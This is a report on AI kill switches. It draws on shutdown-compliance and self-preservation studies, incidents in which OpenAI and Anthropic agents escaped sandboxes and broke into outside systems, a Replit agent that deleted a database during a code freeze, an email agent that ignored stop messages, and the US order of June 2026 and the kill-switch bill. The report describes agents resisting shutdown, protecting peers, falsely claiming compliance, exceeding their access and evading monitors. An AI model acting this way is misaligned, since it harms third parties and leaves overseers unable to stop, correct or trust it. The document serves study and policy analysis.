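| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

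When a stop order is unsigned, a model that readily obeys its operator also tends to obey a stranger. Fable 5's 23% may therefore reflect caution about fake requests rather than resistance, especially since it fell to zero once the model could check that a request was real. This suggests that businesses should give their agents a way to verify stop orders.

In the developers' sessions, though, 61% of the failures to stop came after the model had confirmed that the request was genuine. In 18.5% of all failures in those sessions, the model agreed to stop but chose the option for postponing, which looks like a mistake. In about a quarter, its stated reason was that the task came first.

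Whether models stopped also depended on the reason given for the shutdown. On the command-line tasks without the signature check, models failed to stop after 31.1% of warnings that the computing budget had nearly run out, but after only 3.1% of requests that cited a human overseer's emergency halt. Both messages told the model to terminate immediately. Kimi treated one budget warning as a deadline: "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget".

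In 77% of the failures without the signature check, the model kept working without refusing or asking for more time. An operator who watches only for refusals would miss these failures. The tests mostly measured a model's next move in a recorded job, so they don't show how many agents would have stopped if asked again.

### When the agent has to decide about itself

When an operator orders a stop, the agent has little to decide. *SurvAIval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens when a person leaves the decision to the agent. In one scenario, a hospital pharmacy agent discovers that its own dose checks are faulty and has to file the report that will lead to its removal. In others, an agent is asked to give up computing power or hand its work to a replacement.

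Across 15 models and 6,944 conversations, agents showed what the researchers call self-preservation in 26.4% of cases. In 70% of those cases, the outcome the person needed never happened. Rates ranged from 4% for Gemini 4 Argon to 64% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Newer models didn't always have lower rates. Claude Haiku 5.5 had the second-highest rate, 61%, while the older Claude Haiku 4.5 ranked tenth.

These rates are weak evidence about ordinary use, because the researchers designed the main scenarios to provoke resistance. In these handwritten scenarios, the agent faces permanent deletion, nobody will review its actions, and the human stays silent after handing over the decision. The researchers also define resistance broadly. In 43% of its cases, Haiku 5.5 handed the decision back to the human, which they count as delay, though many managers would welcome it.

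Gemini 3.1 Pro has the worst score here, yet it almost always obeyed verified requests from Biyani and colleagues, and it obeyed most of the fake ones too. Simply ordering a model to stop is a very different test from inviting it to decide on its own deletion, and a good score on one doesn't predict a good score on the other.

In 35% of the self-preservation cases, the agent promised to take the required step and never did. In another 9%, it claimed to have taken a step that it hadn't. A manager who read only the conversation would have thought the agent had complied.

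Agents blocked the shutdown less often when it happened by default. When the agent had to carry out the step itself, it resisted and blocked the outcome in 24% of cases. When the step was already scheduled and would go ahead unless the agent interfered, the rate fell to about 16%, although agents objected more often. Restricting the agent instead of deleting it cut the 24% rate to 12%.

#### Protecting other agents

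A business might also ask one agent to help shut down another. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, a 2026 study led by Dawn Song of Berkeley, tested eight models, including GPT 5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. All eight sometimes acted to protect another model from shutdown, and they protected themselves more when another model was present. The highest rate of protection for cooperative peers was 99%.

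"The peer preservation was not mentioned in the prompt at all," Song told Fortune (2026). The models had only read documents describing their past dealings with the other agent. The researchers suggested to Fortune that the models might have a general aversion to harming other agents, possibly learned from human writing. Whatever the cause, a company that relies on one model to switch off another should test that pairing first.

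### Self-preservation, or persistence at a task?

A model that avoids shutdown may be protecting itself, or it may be trying to finish its work under unclear instructions. Much of the disagreement about these experiments is over which explanation is right. An agent's own account isn't enough to tell, because it may leave out the main reason. Zhang and colleagues could read the private reasoning of three models. One of them, gpt-oss-120b, resisted in 79 cases. Its reasoning was mainly about its own survival in 35 of these, but it told the human so in only 17 of those 35.

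A better method is to change one detail and see whether the behaviour changes. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) asks a model whether a better system should replace an existing one, once in the role of the existing system and once in the role of the replacement. The facts are identical, so a different answer reveals a bias towards whichever system the model is playing. In a third version, the model acts as a neutral judge, which shows how hard the decision is in itself.

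Zhang and colleagues did something similar with pairs of scenarios that changed who would bear the cost of a decision:

| Decision | Resistance in one version | Resistance in the other |
|---|---|---|
| Take a knowledge test | 24% if a high score meant the agent's deletion | 5% if the score changed nothing |
| Label data to train a lie detector | 21% if it would monitor the agent | 7% if it would monitor another agent or an employee |
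| Uninstall itself and delete its memory | 54% if the memory held a clinic's only copy of some notes | 10% if it held no such notes |
| Apply a rule for cutting costs | 51% if the rule removed the agent | 64% if the rule removed an ordinary tool |

In the test and the labelling job, agents resisted more when the decision affected them, which task persistence doesn't easily explain. But the clinic's notes raised resistance far more, though they had nothing to do with the agent's survival. In the cost-cutting scenario, agents defended an ordinary tool at least as often as themselves, though that difference could be due to chance. Self-preservation and task persistence therefore each explain some of the results. Task persistence fits the Palisade result better, since clear instructions nearly ended the resistance there.

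The models may have recognized the tests, which could have led them either to play along by resisting or to behave better than they otherwise would. Earlier research that Zhang and colleagues cite supports the second possibility, which would mean that tests understate the problem. Claude Opus 4 misbehaved in 55.1% of runs where it described the situation as real, but in only 6.5% of runs where it called it a test. The effect was smaller in *SurvAIval*, where telling agents that they were in an evaluation lowered resistance only from 68% to 60%. Two of the three models with readable reasoning called almost every scenario a probable test and still resisted in 29% and 48% of cases.

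The two explanations can look the same to someone trying to stop an agent. Soares and colleagues did not assume a survival instinct, and an agent that keeps itself running to finish a list of maths problems behaves as their theory predicts. OpenAI's agents also kept going after their routes were closed in July 2026, and showed no sign of aiming to survive.

The explanation matters more for choosing a remedy. When Zhang and colleagues replaced deletion with restriction, cases in which agents cited their own fate fell from 10% of conversations to 3%, while cases in which they cited the task stayed at 12%. When the researchers instead guaranteed that the work would continue without the agent, cases in which agents cited the task fell by half and the others did not change. The shop could use both remedies by pausing its refund agent rather than deleting it and telling it that an employee will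 take over the open claims. It should still keep the ability to revoke the agent's key, since neither remedy eliminated resistance.

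## What happened when agents crossed their boundaries in practice?

In 2026, agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing broke into outside organisations' computers. Agents have also destroyed data in ordinary use. In each case a boundary failed to contain the agent, and the harm depended on how soon someone noticed and whether that person was willing and able to stop the agent.

### OpenAI and Hugging Face

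The problems at OpenAI began two months before the break-in that was reported in the news. This timeline is based on OpenAI's technical report, and all times are in UTC.

| Date (2026) | What happened |
|---|---|
| May 12 | An agent that lacks a file leaves a note on the internal package service asking other agents for it. Others find such notes and start exchanging messages there. |
| May 26 | Agents reach the internet through the service. Around this time, an internal team sees an agent using the message board and some of the forbidden internet access. |
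| June 26 | Agents gain administrator control of the service. |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool raises an alert. Responders trace it to ExploitGym, the cybersecurity test, and on-call staff advise that stopping the test is not required. |
| July 5 | After the agents' traffic crashes the service, responders discover the takeover and take the service offline. |
| July 7 | OpenAI has repaired the flaws it found and resumes its cybersecurity tests. |
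| July 8 | Agents reach the internet again and set up a new message board. |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face, which cuts off their access on July 13. |
| July 16–17 | Hugging Face announces a security incident. OpenAI, as a customer, asks whether its own data is affected. |
| July 19 | A new alert arrives at 12:03. Responders begin stopping ExploitGym runs at 17:37. |
| July 20 | OpenAI finishes blocking new ExploitGym runs and finds evidence linking its agents to the Hugging Face break-in. |
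| July 23 | Teams report that they have shut down every workload using the affected family of research models. |
| July 29 | OpenAI finds and shuts down one more version of the model that was still running. |

#### What the agents were after

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the best account of the agents' motives. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in five days, and about 700 had joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

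In each ExploitGym task, an agent has to break into a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a hidden piece of text, called a flag. Some of the tasks appear impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198.

The agents soon worked out what the flags were without solving the tasks. But the research paper about ExploitGym, which they had read, led them to believe that a grader would check their transcripts and reject improperly obtained flags. They attacked Hugging Face largely to find out how this grader worked. According to METR, OpenAI wasn't using such a grader, and the agents could have got perfect scores by submitting the flags they already had.

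OpenAI describes the motive a little differently, saying that the agents were looking for solutions to their tasks, but the two accounts overlap. METR had a model classify the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. Learning about the grader was the main motive for around 60, and finding solutions or other agents' transcripts was the main motive for around 30, but most showed an interest in both. METR had no time to check these classifications carefully.

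The agents often recognised in their reasoning that Hugging Face was out of bounds. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another decided that the activity was malicious and stayed out of it, but more than 90% of the 533 agents already established on the message board joined in.

Some agents agreed to experiments that would probably ruin their own task or end their run, because the results would help the other agents. This fits persistence at a task better than self-preservation, though the agents were persisting on behalf of a group that was never supposed to exist.

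OpenAI chose the period METR reviewed, which ended on July 13, and could redact non-public information. The investigators also relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the roughly 1,300 transcripts, which were very long, although agents running on that model had taken part in the attack. METR saw no sign that the model's reports were deceptive, but it isn't confident that it would have noticed. About 7% of the transcripts contained entries that the agents had falsified. As far as METR could tell, these were all small tests.

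#### Containment

OpenAI intended to isolate the agents from the internet and from each other, but the shared package service undermined both boundaries. Communication between agents made the breach of the internet boundary much worse, because an agent that found a way out could tell hundreds of others. When one agent found working Hugging Face credentials that users had exposed online, it posted them on the board.

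The repairs of early July lasted only hours. The first runs in METR's data started at about 21:00 on July 7, and an agent reached a public website at 00:06 on July 8. Within 13 hours of first running commands on one of Hugging Face's machines, the agents had administrative access across several groups of machines. They ran code on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

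#### Detection

*OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI told reporters it had always monitored its agents closely, but only for the "highest risk workloads". Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, told Forlini that closely monitoring agents' logs is elementary. He has a point, since the agents wrote out their plans in plain words and OpenAI had the records.

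Hugging Face noticed the attack independently. Vectra AI, a security vendor, explains that Hugging Face's system uses language models to sort through unusual events. Each event looked like noise on its own, and the attack became visible only when the system connected them. *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, by skybrian-links, quotes Hugging Face's account that it later reconstructed about 17,600 of the attackers' actions.

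The agents were running at OpenAI, which could have stopped them but didn't know about the attack. Hugging Face could only lock them out. On July 13, some agents were still running when their Hugging Face credentials stopped working. One posted a message telling the others, and another decided to wait for the service to recover.

Most of the attackers had already stopped by then. At about 01:30 on July 12, a large share of the agents stopped at once, including the most important coordinators. This was the largest single reduction in the attack, and it may have been accidental. METR thinks some outside process probably killed the agents, but doesn't know which one.

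#### Decision

Most of OpenAI's delay after July 11 was in detecting the problem, but if the delay is counted from June 27, most of it was in deciding how to respond. By June 27, responders knew that agents in the test were using the package service to post messages to each other and to reach the wider network, but the test continued. Only a crash eight days later revealed how far the agents had got.

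The advice on June 27 was less strange than it looks now, because ExploitGym exists to make agents attack software. An alert about hostile activity may have looked like a normal part of the test. Stopping that one run would not have prevented the breach, because the attack came from runs that started after July 7. To prevent it, OpenAI would also have had to keep the tests off until it understood why its agents kept targeting the package service. Instead, it restarted the tests while the leaders responsible for detection and response still didn't understand the importance of the message board.

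Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* describes these as warnings that the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. The warnings may also matter in court because California's lawsuit against OpenAI alleges that the attack was foreseeable.

OpenAI was slow again on July 19, when responders took 5 hours and 34 minutes to begin stopping the runs after an alert about agents attacking OpenAI's own systems. In the meantime, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool itself. They also took control of the machine running their container and created a new administrator account, which responders deleted at 00:55 the next morning.

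If OpenAI's new 30-minute rule had applied to the 12:03 alert, staff would have paused the runs by 12:33, about two hours before the agents read the secrets.

Also on July 19, agents in a separate run with a different model found material that earlier agents had left in the package service. They used it to regain administrator access.

### Anthropic's four break-ins

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company began the search on July 23 and stopped all its cybersecurity tests that day. By the next day it had found three cases in which Claude had broken into real organisations. It found a fourth in August.

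All four cases happened in exercises built by the same outside partner, in which Claude had to break into a fictional company and find a flag. According to the prompt, Claude was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open, so the boundary existed only in the prompt. The prompt also didn't specify which systems were part of the exercise.

Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company in four runs because the company's name was nearly identical to the fictional target's. It recognised that the company was real, but assumed that the organisers had included it. It collected login credentials and reached a database of real customer records, and in one run it deleted a user's account. That run ended after the company's system stopped responding.

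Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public registry of Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it. Anthropic believes these systems all belonged to security firms that routinely test new packages. One of the systems leaked credentials, which Claude used to get into that firm's live database. The registry removed the package within an hour, but Claude was preparing another when its session timed out.

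An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped by itself after identifying the company as real. Anthropic wants this behaviour, but it may have been luck. When researchers reran the model from the point where it had stopped, it stopped again in only about one in twenty runs.

The fourth case, from January 2026, involved a stop control that didn't work. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally cut off its own target, recognised that the task had become impossible and tried to abort. The abort command failed because of a fault in Anthropic's harness. Claude tried to give up seven more times, but it also kept searching, broke into someone else's system and read one person's private information. The run ended when it had used up its token budget, the limit on how much text it could process. A working off switch that the agent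 itself could use would probably have prevented the harm.

Each of the seven runs lasted 10 to 34 hours, according to Anthropic's later and fuller assessment, which does not mention anyone stepping in to stop any of them.

#### Months without detection

The oldest of the first three cases dates back to April, so it went unnoticed for about three months. The January case went unnoticed for about seven months. By July 30, Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations it then knew about, and neither had detected the activity.

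Anthropic first reviewed 141,006 test runs with the help of AI agents, which overlooked the set of transcripts containing the January case. Staff came across those transcripts while gathering material for METR, which is now also investigating these incidents. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

#### A changed explanation

In July, Anthropic said the incidents were closer to an operational failure than a model failure, and that the models had arguably been reasonable to believe they were in a simulation. In September, it largely withdrew that explanation. It had tested the belief by showing fresh copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the incident separately. The copies judged that 79% of the evidence came from real systems, whereas Mythos 5 had clearly acknowledged such evidence in about 1% of its steps during the incident.

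Anthropic now thinks the model interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue. When researchers inserted an unmistakable statement that the system was on the public internet, Mythos 5 stopped trying to publish the package there. Weaker hints made it more likely to acknowledge that the target might be real, but it usually went ahead anyway.

In another experiment, researchers replayed Mythos 5 from points near its harmful actions and reminded it which systems were in scope. It stopped in 90% of replays when the reminder came last in its context, but in only 40% when three more turns followed the reminder. A written boundary given at the start of a 30-hour run is probably even less effective, though the experiment didn't test this.

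The model's reasoning also made a monitor less effective. One of Anthropic's systems for reviewing transcripts after the fact would have flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because its reasoning repeatedly stated that everything was simulated. When researchers removed the reasoning and left the actions, the figure rose to about 50%. Claude Code's auto mode, which isn't given an agent's explanations, would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the internal model's, perhaps because that run looked like a normal exercise.

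Anthropic has since added monitors that halt a test when a model probes its sandbox or unexpectedly reaches the internet. Anthropic says the monitors reliably catch these incidents, but it built them after the first three were known.

Closing the accidental connection would not have prevented every such case. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 also took unauthorised actions when the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave it internet access for the institute's own cybersecurity testing.

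### A false tip to the police

Anthropic's next disclosure, unlike those runs, involved everyday web browsing. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that on July 18, 2026, the company had Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and inexpensive model, invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One was a Philadelphia police page about unsolved murders. *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Claude submitted a tip while posing as someone who might have information.

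The police had marked the tip as spam, so it probably did little damage. But they didn't know where it came from until Anthropic told them on October 7 (CBS News, *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*, 2026). That was 81 days after Claude sent the tip, and the police called the delay unacceptable.

Two days later, Anthropic published a wider report on unintended actions during its tests and internal use, some of them on websites run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic judged the effects minimal but suspended live internet access in all its internal evaluations.

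The suspension is broad given that most of the problems were small, but a narrower measure would be hard to design. An agent that works on random live pages can submit any form it finds, and a network rule can't separate a harmless newsletter form from a police one. Anthropic could run much the same test on stored copies of the pages, and no one would receive the forms the agent submits.

### Replit and OpenClaw

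In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an application with a coding agent made by Replit. By his own account on X, he had declared a code freeze, which meant the agent was not to change anything without permission. The agent deleted his live database anyway, including records on roughly 1,200 executives and as many companies. It then told him that he couldn't restore the data, but he was able to.

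Lemkin noticed the deletion himself, but only after it was complete, so a stop button would not have helped. He complained that Replit offered no way to enforce a freeze. Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, replied publicly that the deletion should never have been possible. He said Replit was starting to separate development databases from live ones automatically, which replaces an instruction to the model with a boundary outside it.

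In February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, connected her email to OpenClaw, an open-source agent running on a computer in her home. She wrote on X that she had told it to suggest messages for deletion and wait for her approval. This had worked for weeks on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was so much larger that the agent had to condense its record of the conversation. She believes it lost her instruction in the process, and it then started deleting her email.

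Yue saw this happening and sent several messages from her phone telling the agent to stop, but it kept going, so she had to run to the computer and end the process there. She noticed the problem and decided to act almost immediately. The delay came entirely from stopping the agent, because her messages worked only if the agent obeyed them. Revoking its access to her email account, which she could have done from any device, would have been a better remote switch, though few people would think of it in that moment.

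### How long it took

| Case | Who noticed | Time to detect | Time from detection to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's package service, June 2026 | OpenAI's monitoring tool | About a day after the takeover | Eight days |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | Under three days for Hugging Face; nine for OpenAI | Hugging Face cut access on July 13, before OpenAI knew |
| OpenAI's own systems, July 19, 2026 | OpenAI's monitoring tool | Unclear | 5 hours 34 minutes until staff began stopping runs |
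| Anthropic's first three cases, 2026 | Anthropic's review | Up to about three months | The runs had already ended |
| Anthropic's fourth case, January 2026 | Anthropic, while gathering transcripts | About seven months | The run had already ended |
| False police tip, July 2026 | Anthropic | Up to 81 days | Claude had already sent the tip |
| Replit, July 2025 | The user | Unclear | The deletion was already complete |
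| OpenClaw, February 2026 | The user | Almost immediate | Minutes |

In half of these cases, the agent had finished before anyone noticed, so even a perfect kill switch would have been too late. Better boundaries or faster detection would have helped more. A stop could still have made a difference in the three cases at OpenAI and the one involving Yue's inbox.

The table can't show how often agents cross their boundaries. Anthropic's first search found six such runs among 141,006, or about one in 23,500, but it missed a seventh. Most of those runs also differed from ordinary use, because the models had been told to attack something and ran without the usual safeguards. For Replit and OpenClaw, nobody outside the companies knows how many sessions ended without trouble.

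The detection times in the table are probably shorter than is typical, because undetected cases can't appear there. Anthropic found its break-ins only because OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to look, and a company with few logs would have found nothing. The table also leaves out boundaries that worked, because a payment service that rejects a wrongful refund produces a line in a log rather than a public report. These cases can therefore show how particular safeguards failed, but not which ones fail least often.

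Most of the accounts also come from the parties they could damage most. OpenAI decided what METR could publish about its agents' reasoning, and Anthropic's first explanation was replaced after about six weeks. The Replit and OpenClaw cases rely largely on two users' online posts, and neither had an independent investigation like METR's.

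## Who decides on a shutdown, and what does it cost?

A working kill switch can still go unused, because somebody has to decide to use it. On a busy Saturday, the only person watching the shop's refund agent may be a junior employee who doesn't know whether she has the authority to switch it off. She can't tell whether the agent is faulty or customers are returning a bad batch of kettles. If she stops the agent and is wrong, she will have to explain a queue of angry customers, but nobody is likely to blame her for waiting another ten minutes.

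Whole companies have a similar problem. "The incentives are just not aligned to use a kill switch," Vermeer, the RAND scientist, told Hall, because a shutdown has competitive and operational costs. A simple rule shows how those costs can distort the decision:

```
stop if   chance of a real fault × damage a stop would prevent   >   cost of stopping
```

Suppose stopping the agent would cost the shop £10,000 in lost business, and a real fault would do £200,000 of damage. Stopping makes sense once the chance of a fault passes 5%. But if most of the damage would fall on small sellers, and the shop expects to pay for only a quarter of it, the shop saves money by waiting until the chance reaches 20%.

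Nitzberg pointed out to Hall that people may also have to decide before they have all the information. OpenAI's on-call staff were in that position on June 27, when they advised that stopping ExploitGym was not required. Kahana, the Stanford researcher, thinks a kill switch is hopeless unless the company has settled its policies in advance. Under OpenAI's 30-minute rule, for example, an engineer who is still unsure when the time runs out no longer has to justify a pause. Such a rule becomes expensive when dangerous runs are rare, because most alarms will then be false.

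### 509 alarms, nine of them justified

Suppose a company's agents run 100,000 times a day, and 10 of these runs are dangerous. A detector catches 90% of the dangerous runs and wrongly flags 0.5% of the safe ones.

| | Dangerous runs | Harmless runs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9 | 500 | 509 |
| Not flagged | 1 | 99,490 | 99,491 |
| All runs | 10 | 99,990 | 100,000 |

Only 9 of the 509 alarms are justified, or about 1 in 57. Harmless runs outnumber dangerous ones by almost 10,000 to 1, so even a detector that rarely misjudges a harmless run raises far more false alarms than real ones.

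These assumptions may be optimistic. Anthropic's first search of its cybersecurity tests found about one break-in per 23,500 runs, even though those models had been told to attack something. An error rate of 0.5% per run is hard to achieve when a detector judges each action separately. Claude Code's auto mode wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary tool calls. If such errors were independent, a harmless run with 200 calls would have a 55% chance of at least one wrongful block.

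Making the detector more sensitive hardly helps. Even if it caught all 10 dangerous runs, only 10 of 510 alarms would be justified. Cutting the share of safe runs it wrongly flags to 0.05% would help much more, since 9 of about 59 alarms would then be justified.

Under the rule above, automatically killing every flagged run is worthwhile only if a dangerous run would do more than 57 times as much damage as one kill costs. If killing a run wastes £100 of work, the damage has to exceed about £5,700. If a brief pause wastes £5, the damage has to exceed about £280. A company can therefore justify pausing agents on weaker evidence than it would need to kill them.

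The refund shop could first hold new payments in a queue while the agent keeps answering customers. If a second, slower check also detected a problem, the shop could pause the agent, and if a person confirmed the problem, it could revoke the agent's key. In the larger company, if the second check confirmed 8 of the 9 dangerous runs and cleared all but 10 of the harmless ones, staff would have 18 alarms to read each day instead of 509. Nearly half would be real, but the company would miss one more dangerous run.

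Automatic shutdowns still make sense where the possible damage is enormous or stopping does little harm. For example, Anthropic's monitors halt a test when a model unexpectedly reaches the internet. Some false alarms are acceptable there because the company can usually run the test again.

OpenAI's developer guide *Misalignment monitoring* warns that an alert marked as paused shows only that OpenAI registered a block. The agent's work may not have stopped, and its earlier actions may not have been reversed, so the customer has to check its own records.

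### The order of June 12, 2026

In June 2026, the US government made a shutdown decision that would otherwise have been Anthropic's. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. They share one underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Amazon researchers then found a way past Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

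At 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The company now needed an export licence to give any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world. This included Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The law firm HSF Kramer reports that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply.

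Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available. Asking users for a passport at login would not have been enough. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* notes that requests also arrive through other companies' software, internal tools and autonomous agents. If the shop's refund agent had run on Fable 5, its requests would have reached Anthropic from the shop's server, with no sign of who was supervising the agent.

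The two sides disagreed about how serious the problem was. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said Anthropic had refused the government's request to fix the vulnerability or withdraw the model. According to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), he described the result of the bypass as the "operability of a cyber weapon". Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the bypass was narrow and had exposed only minor, already known flaws. It also complained that the letter gave no details of the government's concern.

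Anthropic later reported that every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. If that is right, switching off Fable 5 did little to keep such code from attackers. Anthropic ran those tests itself and had an obvious interest in the result. But it also reported that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation agreed that both the old and the new safeguards were extremely strong.

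The government reopened access in two steps. On June 26, Lutnick lifted the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff. Fable 5 stayed unavailable, even though it was the version with more safeguards. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On June 30, 18 days after the order, he lifted the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored access the next day.

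By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller model that screens requests. It blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding. The response to these false alarms is at least graded, because Anthropic tells Fable 5's users about the block and passes the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

#### Was the order legal?

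The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which takes effect immediately and privately tells one company that it needs a licence. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not need to.

Lutnick's letter cited two legal grounds, which Mayer Brown examines in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One is a law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a rule meant to keep American technology from military intelligence agencies in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities give some factual basis for concern about those agencies, but finds no precedent for using the rule against every foreign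 person.

Both grounds also require an export, and using a model over the internet probably isn't one. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, the export control bureau said that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026, the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests its members thought existing law didn't cover it.

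Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers how the government might answer that access to a model amounts to handing over the technology. A foreign laboratory can ask the model huge numbers of questions and train its own on the replies, a process called distillation. But engineers can also reconstruct a program's source code from the version that runs on a computer, and the export rules don't treat showing that version to a foreigner in the United States as an export.

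Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, was more sympathetic to the government, calling its authority plausible. The model's weights are the clearest case of controlled technology, but they never leave Anthropic's servers, so controls on them would affect foreign employees and not ordinary users. Individual answers might also count if they gave someone the information needed for a cyberattack. That would justify a ban on all foreign access only if Anthropic's filters didn't work, which was the fact in dispute.

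The one customer lawsuit over the order ended before a court settled the question. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* recounts that Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, sued on June 23 and dropped the case once access returned. The legal case for the order looks weak, but that made little practical difference, because a company with 90 minutes to comply and the threat of prosecution will shut off access before it challenges the order.

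#### What a selective stop needs

The government wanted to exclude one group of users, but the only available control excluded everyone. A company can block one group selectively only if it can already tell that group apart from its other users. The partial reopening on June 26 was possible because Mythos 5 went to a short list of named organisations. Fable 5 had many more users, and they were harder to identify.

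Companies can prepare for this, though some measures intrude on users' privacy. HSF Kramer notes that during the shutdown Anthropic changed its privacy policy to say that it may collect users' citizenship and nationality. Sorting customers by organisation, account or type of use would be less intrusive. It would also suit most safety problems better, because a dangerous request is no safer when it comes from a citizen. The refund shop can prepare by testing its agent on a second model before it needs one.

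### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on July 23, 2026. Lieu's office complained that in June the Commerce Department "had to awkwardly use an export law" (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). The main terms below come from the bill's text (U.S. House of Representatives, *AI Kill Switch Act*, 2026).

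| | Under the bill |
|---|---|
| Systems covered | AI systems whose development used computing worth more than $100 million at US cloud prices |
| Companies covered | Those that offer such a system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year |
| Required capability | Stop the model's output, cut off users, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the system down |
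| Reporting | Within 15 days of learning of a covered incident |
| Who may order a stop | The Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence |
| Maximum penalty | $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions |

The refund shop would be far too small to fall under the bill, but an order against its model provider could still stop its agent.

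The Secretary could issue an order only after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. There are four kinds:

1. sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
2. unintended conduct by the system that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million of economic damage;
3. concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
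4. loss of control, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

The second has a high threshold, but the fourth requires no harm, so an agent that changed its own safety restrictions without permission could qualify even if nothing else happened.

None of the four counts if it happens during red-teaming (deliberately attacking a system to test it) or other structured testing. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the Hugging Face attack began during such a test, involving an unreleased OpenAI model. The department could reply that the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, which the agents had left. A company could still dispute an order on that point for weeks.

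The bill also fits the June dispute poorly, because people getting past a model's safeguards is not clearly any of the four incidents. So the bill may not cover either event that Lieu's office says it addresses. The draft on Lieu's website is dated July 13, about a week before OpenAI disclosed the attack, which may explain part of the mismatch.

An order would have to be proportionate to the incident. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and records, notify users where practicable and confirm that it had complied, which the government would then verify. The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. If the Secretary didn't answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also go to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order.

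In late November, the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected as their caucus chair, wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended.

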